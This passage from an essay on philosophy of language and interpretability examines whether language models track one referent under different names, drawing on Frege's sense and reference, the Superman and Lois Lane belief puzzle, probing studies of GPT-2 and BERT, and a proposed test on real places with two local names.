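Turning "Obama" into "Barack Obama" adds 7 characters, counting the space, to make 12, so *D* is 7/12, or 0.58. Across all values of *D*, the five models scored between 0.66 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Their scores fell noticeably once *D* passed 0.8, as it does for Taugrés and Saski Baskonia, and Llama 2 7B scored 0.5 on such cases. On the opposite task, separating things that share a name, the models scored between about 0.8 and 0.9, though the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. In Llama 2 7B, the representations of the country Georgia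 and the US state of Georgia were mixed together at first and clearly separate by layer 8.

The hidden states in this experiment also reflected the surrounding sentence. Two reports about a Spanish basketball team share much of their content whatever the team is called, so some of the clustering may come from the topic rather than the team's identity. Comparing Saski Baskonia with a rival in the same league would be a stricter test than comparing it with Barack Obama.

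A change that makes a model more stable under reversal could make it less stable under renaming. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) attributes the reversal curse to inconsistent and entangled representations of concepts, and proposes a memory layer that gives each name its own concept. The paper acknowledges that this would hinder learning wherever one thing has two names. For example, such a model would treat Hesperus and Phosphorus, both names for Venus, as separate objects.

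### Frege's puzzle

The philosopher Gottlob Frege wondered how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can tell someone something new when "Hesperus is Hesperus" can't. Both names stand for Venus, so if a name contributed nothing to a sentence except the thing it stands for, both sentences would say that Venus is Venus. In a passage that *Three Dogmas, a Puzzle and its Solution* (2023) quotes, Frege considers whether such a statement is about the names, but notes that two names are related in this way only because they both designate something.

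Frege's solution was that a name has a sense as well as a reference. He described sense as "the mode of presentation" (quoted in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, 2025). "Hesperus" presents Venus as a bright star in the evening, and "Phosphorus" as a bright star in the morning. Someone can understand both names without knowing that they refer to the same planet, just as someone can see a building from the north one day and from the south the next without realising it is the same building.

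The puzzle shows that a reader can be too stable across names. In the Superman stories, the reporter Lois Lane does not know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman, so she can believe that Clark Kent is weak and Superman is strong without contradicting herself. A reader who treated the names as interchangeable would conclude that she believes one man is both weak and strong. Treating them as names of two men would avoid that mistake, but the reader would then lose track of Clark Kent whenever he appeared as Superman.

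Suppose a story says that Superman hurt his left hand while Lois was watching. The table compares three kinds of reader.

| Question | Interchangeable names | Two people | One person, two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Clark Kent's hand hurt? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does Lois think Clark Kent's hand is hurt? | Yes | No | No |

Only the last reader gets both right, by recognising that the names refer to one person while still distinguishing between them. Similarly, someone looking at Cohen's half-shaded cup sees that it is one colour and also sees the shadow. A model could treat names this way if its hidden state for a mention combined a part for the person with a part for the name, as its states for words seem to combine a concept with a language. Changing only the name part from "Superman" to "Clark Kent" should then change the model's answer about what Lois thinks but not its answer about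 the hand.

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether two early models, GPT-2 XL and BERT-Large, represent when using a different name for the same thing can change whether a sentence is true. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are true in the same circumstances. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not, since she may not know that Gagarin was the first person in space. A probe sorted such pairs perfectly, but it could do so by detecting verbs like "wants". Wu and colleagues therefore joined the two kinds of clause into one sentence and changed the name in only one of them. The probe's accuracy dropped to 50% for GPT-2 and 51% for BERT, which is chance. With GPT-2, it correctly classified 85% of the pairs where the change made no difference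 but only 16% of those where it did, so it usually classified the two expressions as interchangeable.

Both models are tiny by current standards. Newer ones are better at following what characters know. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study by Trott and colleagues of 41 open-weight models, in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character was implied to know. Lois is a harder case than someone who hasn't seen what is in a cup. She has seen both Superman and Clark Kent many times but doesn't know that they are the same man.

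### Tracking people who don't exist

Superman does not exist, but that doesn't change any of the answers about his hand. Alice and Bob were invented too, yet the Llama model matched them to their countries almost perfectly. A model can evidently keep track of someone through a text even if that person doesn't exist. It might then be tracking only an entry in a record of the discourse. In 1982, the linguist Irene Heim described understanding a text in roughly these terms, as keeping a file with a card for each individual, opening a new card for "a woman" and adding to an old one for "she". Wu and colleagues mention earlier work by Li and colleagues that found evidence of this kind of meaning in language models.

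Fiction alone doesn't show that the model's states are never about real things. A video game player sees one ball bounce around the screen although there is no ball, but the same visual system tracks real balls in the park. An entry in a record can also be about something outside the record. A police file on a suspect is a set of notes, but it is about a person if the suspect exists. The model uses the entry to keep its information together, which leaves open what the information is about.

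The comparison with the video game has a limit. On Burge's account, a perception that attributes something to "that ball" fails if there is no ball. However, a reader who follows Superman through a story makes no mistake, as long as they know it is a story. A model therefore needs to mark some of its entries as fictional, so that it can say where Clark Kent works without treating him as a real person.

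Some philosophers would say that meaning doesn't depend on an object. Millière and Buckner describe Piantadosi and Hill's view that a concept gets its meaning from its connections with other concepts, which explains how "perpetual motion machine" can be meaningful although no such machine exists. This view works well for fictional characters, but it does less to explain how an entry for Napoleon could be about the man himself rather than about anyone who fit the same connections.

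The object and the record are sometimes hard to separate. Millière and Buckner discuss a puzzle from Lederman and Mahowald about models that draw a picture out of typed characters and then name its parts. Each named part is a real object made of text, like a poem that Claire and a chatbot revise together. Its characters are in the context, and both the model and the user can refer back to it.

Two names can refer to the same real thing even if nobody has ever written that they do. Hesperus and Phosphorus were both Venus before any astronomer said so. Suppose some residents write about "the mill bridge" and others about "the old crossing", and no message says whether these are the same. If both have a cracked third arch and closed on the same Monday, a good reader will probably conclude that they are one bridge, and will be right if only one such bridge exists. In a novel, the same conclusion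 would be right only if the author had one bridge in mind. To test a model, researchers could collect messages about real places with two local names, remove every statement that connects the names, and check which names the model treats as the same place against a map it had never received. They would also need pairs of different bridges with similar descriptions, because a model that merged those just as readily would be tracking the descriptions rather than the bridges.
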